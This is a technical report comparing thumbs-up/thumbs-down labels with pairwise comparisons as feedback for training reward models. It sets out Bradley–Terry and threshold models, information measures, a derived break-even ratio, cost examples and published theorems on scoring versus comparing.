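# Thumbs-Up/Thumbs-Down Feedback Versus Pairwise Comparisons for Aligning AI Models

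## The two kinds of feedback and what "scales better" means

Developers train large language models partly on people's judgements of the models' responses. A *binary label* is a judgement of a single response, seen alone, as good or bad, such as a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Ordinary use produces binary labels as a by-product, while comparisons usually come from paid annotators. It is therefore of practical interest how many binary labels are as useful as one comparison, and whether any number of them can make up for the information a single label leaves out.

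### One prompt, two responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. The question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and added a reminder to check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

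Recorded as a comparison, that judgement shows only that the annotator preferred the second response to the first. It leaves out how much better the second response was and why, as *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out for comparisons in general. It also leaves out whether either response was good. An annotator shown two wrong names could still have picked one, and the record would look the same.

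Now suppose users see the two answers separately, each with thumbs buttons underneath. A user who knows the facts will probably give the Zuma answer a thumbs down and the Ramaphosa answer a thumbs up. Together, these labels give the same ranking as the comparison, and they also show that one answer is acceptable and the other is not. But if the Zuma answer were changed to just "Cyril Ramaphosa", both answers would probably get a thumbs up. The labels then wouldn't show which one people prefer, while a comparison still would.

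*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an extreme case. The data points come from a bell curve with an unknown centre, and each point's reward is proportional to the curve's height at that point. The reward is always above zero, so if the threshold for approval is zero, every point gets a positive label and the labels add no information beyond the points themselves. Comparisons still show which of two points has the higher reward, and they locate the centre quickly.

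Binary labels also depend on which prompts users happen to type. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up labels will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels on coding prompts, so a difference between the two groups may reflect the subject rather than the quality of the answers. A comparison avoids this problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

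### From labels to a trained model

The usual training sequence starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers first fine-tune it on good example answers. Next, annotators compare responses, and the developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the *reward*, that represents how good the response is. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards.

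The language model being trained is called the *policy*. The *reference model* is a frozen copy from the fine-tuning stage, and the training objective penalizes the policy for drifting away from it. According to Liu and colleagues, this penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves too far can exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and compute a reward from how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with comparisons, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does it with binary labels.

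### The two formulas

To learn a reward from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

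Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from assumptions about how annotators choose. Each response has a fixed true value, which each annotator perceives with a personal error. The annotator picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the annotator's errors on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

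Real data may not fit the model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it fits only if each response can be given a positive score so that the odds of A beating B equal A's score divided by B's. This is a strong requirement, because if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by exactly 4 to 1.

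The matching formula for a thumbs up replaces the rival response with a bar:

P(thumbs up for A) = σ(r(A) − τ)

The bar τ is the *approval threshold*, the quality above which a person tends to approve. Giving a binary label therefore amounts to comparing a response with a standard in the judge's head. Jung and colleagues use a loss function of this form, which applies a classifier to the reward minus a shift. They set the shift midway between the average rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, so it is a training device and doesn't measure anyone's standards.

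How well thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels distinguish two responses depends on the threshold for a thumbs up. If the responses have rewards of 2 and 1 and the threshold is 0, the better one gets a thumbs up 88% of the time and the worse one 73%. With a very lenient threshold of −3, the figures are 99% and 98%, and it would take a great many labels to tell the two apart. In a pairwise comparison, the better response wins 73% of the time with either threshold.

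People also differ in how good an item must be for them to approve of it. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models this mathematically with a separate threshold for every user, so that some users approve of most items and others reject most of them. Strictly, then, each person needs their own τ, but a dataset that pools thousands of anonymous clicks usually doesn't identify who made each one.

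### The undetermined zero point

Adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to the South Africa question leaves the differences between answers unchanged. Every Bradley–Terry probability therefore stays the same, and no number of comparisons could reveal the change. The same is true if we add 10 for this prompt and subtract 50 for the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that the zero level of a comparison-trained reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, and that its raw score is not an absolute measure of usefulness.

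Such a shift does change the probability of a thumbs-up, because the threshold stays fixed. Binary labels determine the difference r − τ between the reward and the threshold, so it is natural to set zero at the threshold. A response with a positive reward is then more likely than not to be approved. This works well if one threshold applies everywhere. But if people are stricter about medical questions than about poems, a reward of zero corresponds to a different level of quality for each.

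The lack of a zero point for the reward often does no harm when training a policy. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier result that adding a prompt-specific amount to the reward changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best policy under the usual objective. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly.

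A score's zero point matters when somebody has to decide whether the best available answer is good enough to show, most obviously for safety. Jiang and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, a system whose data include both comparisons and a binary label for whether each response is harmless. Training pushes the scores of safe and unsafe responses to opposite sides of zero.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a harder version of the problem, in which people disagree about some responses more than others and the model must estimate that spread as well as the average. Comparisons then cannot determine the level or the scale of the reward. Fang and colleagues prove that binary labels at two known thresholds determine both. If 84% of judgements put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, its average reward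 equals the higher threshold and its spread (one standard deviation) equals the distance between the two. The labels in their experiments came from existing scores and reward models, so the experiments do not test how reliably people would give such labels.

### How people judge, how the data are stored, and what the loss does

Much confusion in this literature comes from treating three decisions as one: what to ask the judge, how to record the answer, and which *loss* (the formula that training tries to minimize) to use. Any of these can be pairwise while the others are not.

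TRL, a widely used training library, stores the two kinds of feedback in different formats. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* shows a "preference" record with a prompt ("The sky is"), a chosen completion ("blue") and a rejected one ("green"). An "unpaired preference" record holds the prompt, one completion and a True or False label. The library offers a conversion from the paired format to the unpaired one, but not the reverse, because a single labelled response has no second response to compare it with. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the software automatically splits any paired data it receives, marking each chosen response True and each rejected one False.

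That split adds information the annotators never gave, because a response that narrowly lost to an excellent one becomes "False" even though no annotator called it bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the same conversion in their experiments, turning n comparisons into 2n binary labels, and they call the assumption behind it naive. Their well-known finding that KTO matches or beats DPO is therefore much better evidence about the two losses than about thumbs-up clicks. Even when they kept only one response per prompt, its label still recorded whether it had won a comparison.

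Pairs can also be built from scores on single responses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine methods that do this in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, so the pairing is an "algorithmic choice" rather than a property of the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by contrast, uses real reactions from Meta AI, a deployed chatbot whose users could leave a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a "love" reaction on a response.

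| Case | What the judge did | How the data were stored | What the loss used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Compared two responses | Pairs | Difference between two rewards |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO | Mostly compared responses | Binary labels, after splitting | One response at a time |
| Jung and colleagues, simulated thumbs | An AI model scored each response | Binary labels: top score up, the rest down | One response at a time |
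| Methods that Lee and colleagues study | Scored each response | Pairs built from scores | Difference between two rewards |
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Reacted to one response | Binary labels | One response at a time |

Only the last row has binary labels at every step. The other rows can still inform the choice between formats, but readers need to check which of the three decisions each experiment varied.

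### Ratings are a third format

Two rows of the table begin with scores, which are neither binary labels nor comparisons. A *rating* places one response on a scale with more than two levels, commonly 1 to 5. Much of the research comparing "absolute" and "relative" feedback uses ratings as the absolute kind, so its results apply only partly to thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback.

The trouble with personal standards does carry over to thumbs feedback. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Their choices between two options varied less. Option A won between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, depending on the annotator, though some never declared a tie and one did so in about a quarter of cases. Someone whose average score is 2.30 would presumably give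 fewer thumbs up too.

A five-point scale records more detail than a thumbs label. It has four cut-offs instead of one, so it can separate a decent answer from an excellent one when both would get a thumbs up. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that absolute scores already struggle to capture subtle differences because there is nothing to compare against, and a binary label can record even fewer of them. But people using a thumbs button don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4, which is one source of noise in ratings. The measured gap between ratings and comparisons could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap between binary labels and comparisons.

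### Three senses of "scales better"

Researchers disagree even about which format is cheaper to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe comparisons as scarce and expensive. Jiang and colleagues describe them as easy to collect but low in information, and Pukdee and colleagues say people find them far easier to give than calibrated scores. Most of this disagreement comes from using different baselines, since comparisons cost more than yes-or-no clicks but less than careful numerical scores. "Scales better" is similarly ambiguous and can mean at least three things.

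"Scales better" can mean more accuracy per label. If one team trains a reward model on 10,000 binary labels and another trains one on 10,000 comparisons, the better kind of feedback by this measure is the one that produces the model closer to the truth. The *break-even ratio* is the number of binary labels that give the same accuracy as one comparison. Because a comparison covers two responses, an experiment with n comparisons and 2n binary labels holds the amount of judged text equal but has twice as many binary judgements as comparisons.

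"Scales better" can also mean more accuracy per unit of money or reading time. Suppose the break-even ratio is 3. Binary labels are the better buy if a comparison costs five times as much as a label, but comparisons are better if they cost only twice as much. So even with the same break-even ratio, the better format can differ between a company with millions of users and a laboratory that pays annotators by the hour.

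The remaining sense of "scales better" is the accuracy a format reaches with unlimited labels, which depends more on the kind of error in the labels than on its size. *Label noise* is random error, such as pressing the wrong button or not paying attention for a moment. It averages out, and in simple cases four times as many labels halve the typical error. *Systematic error* pushes labels in the same direction each time, so more labels don't reduce it. For example, if the strictest users mostly ask about code, coding answers will look worse than they are, and more labels from the same users won't correct this.

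This limits the main argument for binary labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the idea that more data could compensate for a weaker signal. More data can compensate for noise, but not for a threshold that shifts with the topic or the user, unless the training method corrects for the shift.

Comparisons also have limits that more data doesn't remove. Sun and colleagues prove that enough comparisons recover the true reward up to an additive constant, but their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that when it doesn't, training settles on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's choices, however much data there is. *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which tested language models as judges, reports that side-by-side judgement amplifies unimportant differences in tone and style. More comparisons won't correct for a judge that consistently favours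 a confident tone.

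## How much one label tells in a simple model

A binary label and a comparison each have two possible values, so neither can carry more than one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) notes this limit for comparisons. Real labels carry much less than one bit because judges make mistakes and disagree.

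### Bits per label

Suppose one of two responses is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a judge picks correctly with probability p. The judge's choice then carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the judge has chosen. A judge who is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03 bits of information per choice. This rises to 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.53 bits at 90%, about eighteen times as much as at 60%. The same formula applies to a thumbs-up/thumbs-down label if half of all responses deserve a thumbs up and judges err equally often in both directions.

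*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, provides some real values. Ten participants judged pairs of responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If a person is right with probability p on each occasion, independently, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to p = 80%, or 0.28 bits per comparison. Agreement was 73.9% (0.38 bits) when people had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% (0.13 bits) when they had called it "slightly better". These figures are rough because the sample is small and a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent.

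A binary label carries at most one bit, and it carries less when most responses get the same verdict. If users approve 95% of responses, even a judge who never errs supplies only 0.29 bits per label on average, because the verdict is easy to guess in advance. Comparisons avoid this problem if the two responses appear in random order, because each position is then equally likely to win.

Unpredictable labels are not always informative, though. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge who pays no attention and in effect tosses a coin. The label is then as unpredictable as possible but carries no information about the responses. From the labels alone, an even split between two equally good answers looks the same as an even split that arises because nobody noticed a serious flaw.

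It is also difficult to choose between the formats by counting bits, because a binary label tells us whether a response clears the approval threshold, while a comparison tells us which response is better. A fair assessment has to measure how much each format tells us about the same quantity, and the obvious choice is the difference in reward between the two responses.

### Information about a difference in reward

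*Fisher information* is the standard measure of how much information one label gives about a quantity. It is high when a small change in that quantity causes a large change in the label's probability, relative to the label's randomness. If one label has Fisher information I, an unbiased estimate from n such labels has a variance of at least 1/(nI), and good methods come close to this bound when n is large.

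Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison has Fisher information q(1 − q) about the reward difference, where q is the probability that the first response wins. This equals 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched, 0.20 when one wins 73% of the time and 0.05 when it wins 95% of the time. In Xing's version, the judge's level of attention multiplies the reward difference, and the information shrinks with the square of attention, so a judge who is half as attentive must supply about four times as many labels. Xing also gives a minimum number of comparisons for deciding which response is better. With a reward difference of 0.2 and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the minimum is 82 at full attention and 325 at half attention.

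Fisher information is highest for evenly matched pairs, while the number of bits is highest for pairs that judges get right 90% or 100% of the time. The number of bits measures how much a label reveals about which response is better, and Fisher information measures how much it reveals about the size of the difference. In an easy pair, a few labels are enough to show which response is better, but because the same response wins nearly every time, more labels reveal little about how much better it is. A reward model is trained to predict the size of the difference too, so Fisher information is more useful for the rest of this calculation.

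In the logistic model, the probability that A wins a comparison with B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), and the probability that A gets a thumbs up is σ(r(A) − τ). Either kind of label carries a maximum information of 0.25. At that maximum, n comparisons estimate the difference in reward with a variance of 4/n. If n thumbs labels are split evenly between the two responses, the estimate of each reward has a variance of 8/n, so the estimated difference has a variance of 16/n. By this first estimate, four thumbs labels give as much information about the difference as one comparison.

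But using the same σ in both formulas assumes that comparisons and thumbs up are equally noisy. A comparison includes the judge's errors about two responses, while a thumbs up includes the error about only one, so the noise can be equal only if something else adds to it in the thumbs up. That extra noise would most naturally come from raters having different approval thresholds.

### The break-even ratio

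The derivation below is original to this report. It models the two sources of noise explicitly and uses the normal (Gaussian) distribution, which makes the calculations simpler than the logistic function would. The closest published model is in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026), which studies how to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, using both thumbs ratings and comparisons. In that model, too, the noise in a thumbs rating includes both the rater's misjudgement of the item and uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

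Suppose a rater's impression of a response equals its true reward r plus a random error with variance s². Approval thresholds vary between raters, with mean τ and variance t². Responses A and B have nearly equal rewards, both close to τ. The aim is to estimate the difference d = r(A) − r(B).

In a comparison, the judge picks the response that makes the better impression. The errors on A and B together have variance 2s², so

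P(A preferred to B) = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability just as σ does. Near d = 0, this probability rises above 50% by d/(2s√π). The share of wins in n comparisons has a variance of 1/(4n). Dividing that by the square of the slope, 1/(4πs²), gives the variance of the estimated difference:

Variance from n comparisons = πs²/n

For a binary label, the judge's error and the rater's personal threshold both add noise, so

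P(thumbs up for A) = Φ((r(A) − τ) / √(s² + t²))

Near the threshold, the slope is 1/√(2π(s² + t²)). Suppose a different rater gives each of the n labels, with half the labels going to A and half to B. Each approval rate then has a variance of 1/(2n), and the gap between the two rates has a variance of 1/n. Dividing by the squared slope gives:

Variance from n binary labels = 2π(s² + t²)/n

The break-even ratio is the second variance divided by the first:

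Break-even ratio = 2(1 + t²/s²)

If all raters share one threshold (t = 0), two binary labels are worth one comparison. If thresholds vary as much as judgement errors do (t = s), it takes four labels, which matches the logistic count above. If thresholds vary twice as much (t = 2s), it takes ten.

Suppose s = 1 and a developer wants to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1. That takes about 314 comparisons, or 628 binary labels if everyone has the same threshold, 1,257 if t = s, and 3,142 if t = 2s.

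The 2 in the formula combines two effects. Dividing the labels between two responses and then subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the variance by four. Using binary labels also halves the variance, because each label contains one judgement error instead of the two in a pairwise comparison.

A comparison also requires the judge to read two responses, so the ratio per response read is half as large, at 1 + t²/s², or 1, 2 and 5 in the three cases. If everyone applied the same threshold and reading were the only effort involved, the two formats would be equally efficient.

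No one can observe s and t directly, but a developer could estimate the ratio from how often each kind of label is right. Goldberger and Rudi show how to calibrate their model from the accuracy of comparisons between randomly chosen items, the accuracy of thumbs ratings and the share of thumbs up. Suppose half of all items get a thumbs up. If both kinds of label are right 80% of the time, their formulas give a ratio of 2. If comparisons are right 80% of the time and thumbs ratings 70%, the ratio is about 7. This drop of ten percentage points in the accuracy of thumbs ratings more than triples the number of them needed.

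The ratio could also fall below 2. Holding two long answers in mind may cause errors that don't arise when reading one, and the derivation above assumes no such errors. If this extra noise doubled the variance in a comparison, every ratio would halve. Shah and colleagues use worst-case bounds to reach a similar conclusion about comparisons and numerical scores, that the choice between them depends on how noisy each measurement is.

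### When one judge sees both responses

The derivation treats a judge's errors on A and B as independent, but they often won't be. A judge who misunderstands the question will misjudge both answers, perhaps in the same direction. Someone who is in a generous mood will overrate both. In a comparison, the shared part of the error cancels. If the errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the difference between them falls from 2s² to 2s²(1 − c), and the break-even ratio becomes

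2(1 + t²/s²) / (1 − c)

With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio doubles to 4, 8 and 20 in the three cases. Binary labels from different raters don't get this benefit, because a rater who misreads the question when judging A doesn't also judge B.

Binary labels can recover some of this advantage if the same rater judges both responses. The rater's threshold applies equally to A and B, so it cancels out of the difference between them. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* uses this cancellation in a setting without noise, where the same unknown threshold applies to all samples. Any approved sample then has a higher reward than any rejected one, so pairing them gives correct comparisons whatever the threshold is.

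With only two possible labels, however, the cancellation is incomplete. A very lenient rater approves both responses and a very strict one rejects both, so neither rater's labels show which is better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* builds its model around this limitation, with a user's ratings separating two items only if the user's threshold falls between them. In the Gaussian model with independent errors, having each rater judge both responses lowers the break-even ratio from 4 to about 2.7 when t = s, and from 10 to about 4.1 when t = 2s. A developer who pays annotators can have each one judge both responses, but a chatbot user ordinarily sees one answer to each question.

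Another remedy would be to learn each rater's threshold from past labels. Goldberger and Rudi leave that to future work and treat differences between raters as noise, which they describe as a standard simplification. Learning thresholds would also need labels from each rater, and many users click the thumbs buttons too rarely to provide enough.

### High approval rates

So far, both responses have been close to the average threshold, so about half of raters approve each one. This is unrealistic for a good chatbot. If 95% of raters approve each response, each binary label carries about 2.8 times less information about the difference between the two responses than it does at 50% approval.

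As approval rises from 50% to 95%, the variance of the labels falls to about a fifth of its former value, which by itself would make each label a little over five times more informative. But the approval curve also flattens, so a given difference in reward produces only about a quarter of the former gap in approval rates. Information depends on the square of the slope, so the flattening by itself would make each label about 15 times less informative. Together, the two effects make a label about 2.8 times less informative at 95% approval than at 50%.

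| Approval rate of both responses | Binary labels needed, relative to 50% approval | Break-even ratio, t = 0 | Break-even ratio, t = s | Break-even ratio, t = 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 13 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 19 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11 | 28 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 18 | 35 | 89 |

The losses at the bottom of the table depend heavily on the shape of the curve. With the logistic function, the loss is 5.3-fold at 95% approval and 25-fold at 99%. Very low approval rates cause the same losses as very high ones, so the loss at 5% approval equals the loss at 95%.

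Some online marketplaces have approval rates as high as the one in the bottom row of the table. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) reports that the average eBay seller has 99.3% positive ratings. In the Gaussian model, a rating at that approval rate carries about one-twelfth as much information as one at 50%.

If raters keep the same standards, approval also tends to rise as a model improves. Its responses move further above the threshold, almost everyone approves of them, and each new thumbs up carries less information about which of two responses is better. Comparisons don't lose information in this way, because both responses come from the improved model and only the difference between them matters. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback that was adequate for an early version may therefore be a poor choice for a later one.

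Raters may raise their standards as they get used to better answers. The approval rate would then stay near its old level, and the labels would stay informative. But a thumbs up from this year would reflect a higher standard than one from last year, so a developer who pooled labels from both years would underrate the newer responses.

A developer can also raise the threshold by asking a more demanding question. In *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) contrast vague thumbs buttons, which mostly produce positive ratings, with questions such as whether an experience was the best the person has ever had. They show that the vague buttons are far from optimal for ranking items quickly. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomized trial on an online labor market in which more demanding descriptions of the positive levels reduced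 rating inflation and gave more information about sellers' quality. That trial used scales with several levels, so it supports rewording thumbs questions only indirectly.

The wording can also be too strict. If only 1% of users call an answer the best they have ever received, each label carries as little information as it would at 99% approval. In this model, the best question is one that would get a yes from about half of raters on the responses the developer wants to tell apart.

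Shan and colleagues propose asking different users different questions, such as whether an experience was above average or whether it was the best ever. They prove that replacing one question with a suitable pair, each put to half the users, never worsens the ranking and usually improves it. For an item that 40% of users approve, their construction replaces two ratings that each have a 40% chance of approval with one that has an 80% chance and one that has no chance. The expected number of approvals stays the same, but its variance falls from 0.48 to 0.16. The benefit is small when ratings are saturated. If 95% of users approve, the variance falls only from 0.095 to 0.090. A developer with a saturated thumbs button needs to move the threshold for approval, which splitting the existing question in two does not do.

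### A price example

This example uses the earlier target of a standard error of 0.1, with s = 1 and thresholds that vary as much as judgement errors. The prices are invented.

If a laboratory pays annotators $1 for a comparison and 50 cents for a binary label, the 314 comparisons cost $314 and the 1,257 binary labels cost about $628. Comparisons are cheaper overall because each one costs twice as much as a binary label but replaces about four of them.

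If a company collects thumbs from its own users and spends 2 cents storing and filtering each one, the same 1,257 labels cost about $25, far less than the comparisons. Even if users approve 95% of the responses, the company needs about 3,570 labels and pays $71.

Binary labels can cost more in total than comparisons even when the price per label is low. If thresholds vary twice as much as judgement errors and users approve 99% of responses, the company needs about 27,900 labels. At 2 cents each, these cost $558, which is more than the comparisons cost.

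### Limits of the model

The calculation assumes that the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Such pairs are common. For example, Xing found ties in 31% of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. When one response is obviously better, each comparison also gives less information, because that response nearly always wins. If A wins 95% of the time and the average threshold lies midway between the responses, the break-even ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2 when t = 0, and from 4 to about 1.8 when t = s. The ratio matters for estimating how much better A is, but a developer who only needs to know which response is better will find out quickly with either format.

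A larger simplification is that the model covers one known pair of responses, with many labels for each. In a deployed chatbot, most responses are seen by only one user. A reward model has to learn from labels on thousands of different prompts and generalize to new ones, which it does by giving similar scores to responses with similar features. In the simple version Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and a comparison depends only on the features in which the two responses differ.

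This changes which comparisons are worth collecting. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, finds that an ideal comparison has an uncertain outcome and is between responses with very different features. Two nearly identical answers would be a perfect pair by the calculation above, but a reward model would learn almost nothing from them.

Generalization across prompts could raise or lower the break-even ratio. Features of the prompt, such as its topic, cancel out in a comparison, whereas a reward model trained on binary labels must use some of its data to learn that users approve of answers on some topics more than others. But a developer who collects four binary labels in place of each comparison can cover up to four times as many prompts, and that variety may help more than precision on any one pair.

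Finally, the model leaves out systematic error and randomly flipped labels. Random flips make labels in both formats less informative, by amounts that depend on the approval rate and the difficulty of the pair.

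## Theorems on scoring versus comparing

The break-even ratio above comes from a model of one pair of responses. Statisticians have also proved results about many items, which describe how error falls as labels accumulate and when one format should beat the other. Most of these theorems contrast pairwise comparisons with numeric scores, so they only partly apply to thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels.

### How error falls with more labels

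A method that estimates the quality of 20 responses from people's labels may do well for some sets of true qualities and badly for others, and nobody knows in advance which set is real. A *minimax* analysis therefore evaluates each method by its average squared error in the worst case. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, so it describes the data rather than a particular algorithm.

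Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, work this out for d items and n labels. In their scoring model, a person gives an item a number equal to its true quality plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Each item receives n/d scores, and the minimax error is

Error per item from scores = dσ²/n

This is the variance of an average. With 20 items, 2,000 scores and a noise variance of 1, each item gets 100 scores, so the squared error per item is 0.01 and the typical estimate is off by about 0.1.

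In their comparison model, a judge picks the item that seems better after Gaussian noise, again with variance σ², has shifted the difference between the two. Every pair gets the same number of comparisons. All qualities lie between −B and B, and n must be large. The theorem doesn't give an exact error but traps it between two bounds:

0.0008κ × dσ²/n ≤ error per item from comparisons ≤ (5/κ²) × dσ²/n

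Here κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)), the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, multiplied by the chance that it loses. When qualities can differ widely, κ is small and the upper bound is high.

The errors from scoring and comparing both fall in proportion to d/n, so a larger dataset doesn't change which format is more accurate. The choice depends on the noise in each kind of label and on the constants in front of d/n. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers, measuring the noise, and choosing a format on that basis.

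Applying the rule requires usable constants, and these are extremely loose. If B and σ both equal 1, κ is about 0.022. The lower bound is then about 0.000018 times d/n, and the upper bound is about 10,100 times d/n, roughly 570 million times larger. For 20 items and 2,000 comparisons, the upper bound is 101, whereas ignoring the data and guessing zero for every item would give an error of at most 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only with more than 10,000 comparisons per item.

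With those values, the theorem proves that comparisons are better if the noise in scores has a standard deviation at least about 100 times that of the noise in comparisons, and that scores are better if their noise is at least about 240 times smaller. Real cases almost certainly lie in between, where the theorem doesn't show which is better. The paper's bounds for the Bradley–Terry model are tighter but still differ by a factor of about 124,000 at the same values.

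In a 2015 version, Shah and colleagues prove the same rates for a wider class of comparison models, including the Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models. They do not specify the constants, and they leave the exact point at which comparisons overtake scores to future work. Their simulations are more informative than their bounds. With B and σ equal to 1, the number multiplying d/n was between 0 and 9 for the best-performing layouts, far below 10,100.

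The 2015 paper also shows that the error depends on which pairs are compared. If each item is compared only with its neighbors in a chain, the error per item grows at least as fast as d²/n instead of d/n, because estimating the difference between the two ends means adding up every error in between. If no chain of comparisons connects two items, their difference cannot be estimated at all. This is normal in preference data for language models, where annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The theorem then applies within each prompt, and only a reward model that generalizes from the features of responses can compare responses across prompts.

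### Extending the result to thumbs

The scoring model in both papers requires a real number from the judge, so it doesn't cover thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback. The comparison model does if the approval threshold is treated as an item that every other item is compared with. This arrangement is a star, one of the best layouts in the 2015 paper.

The error from true binary labels therefore also falls as d/n if everyone shares one threshold. The same holds if thresholds vary at random and a different rater gives each label, but not if strict raters see some responses more often than others.

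The Gaussian model from the previous section can supply the missing constants. The calculation that follows is an extension of that model and not a published theorem. Take d responses of nearly equal quality, all close to the average threshold, and compare all pairs equally often. With s² for the variance of a judge's errors and t² for the variance of thresholds, the break-even ratio becomes

d/(d − 1) × (1 + t²/s²)

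For two responses, this is the earlier formula, 2(1 + t²/s²). For four responses, the factor in front is 1.33, and it approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Going from two responses to four doubles the number of thumbs labels needed to estimate each difference equally well, but it triples the number of comparisons needed, because most comparisons no longer involve the pair being estimated. Comparisons therefore have their largest advantage per label with two responses per prompt, which is the usual setup.

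Numeric scores follow a similar pattern if they contain the same judgement errors and everyone uses the scale alike. With two responses, scores give a variance about 27% higher than the same number of comparisons. With three responses, scores give a slightly lower variance than comparisons, and with many, comparisons give a variance about 57% higher than scores. These gaps are small enough that a modest difference in how carefully people score and compare could reverse them.

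### Why scores don't win automatically

Anyone who has scores can turn them into comparisons by checking which number is larger. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't add information about the unknown quantity behind it. Comparisons computed from scores therefore can't contain more information than the scores did, which might seem to imply that scores are always at least as good as comparisons.

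The theorem is correct, but it applies only to comparisons computed from those scores. When people compare two items directly, they don't seem to score each one and then subtract. Across a range of tasks, Shah and colleagues found fewer errors in direct comparisons than in comparisons computed from other people's scores. Asking for scores and asking for comparisons produce different data with different noise, so the inequality doesn't show which is better.

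The argument doesn't apply to thumbs labels. Neither thumbs labels nor comparisons can be computed from the other, so the inequality couldn't be used to rank them even if both came from the same private score.

### Raters who distort the scale

The theorems so far assume that scores are right on average. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows for raters with a systematic bias. An algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset of prompts, responses and feedback to choose the best response to each prompt. Its loss is the true reward it gives up by choosing a worse one.

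In their model, a response with true reward r receives an average rating of h(r). The function h can stretch or squash the scale but must always increase, so better responses get higher ratings on average. An algorithm can therefore find the best response if it has enough ratings of every response.

The worked example uses h(r) = r², with rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 become average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.17. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. Ji and colleagues describe this as the behavior of opinionated raters who push low scores lower and high scores higher. The formula does lower low scores, but it doesn't raise high ones, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it.

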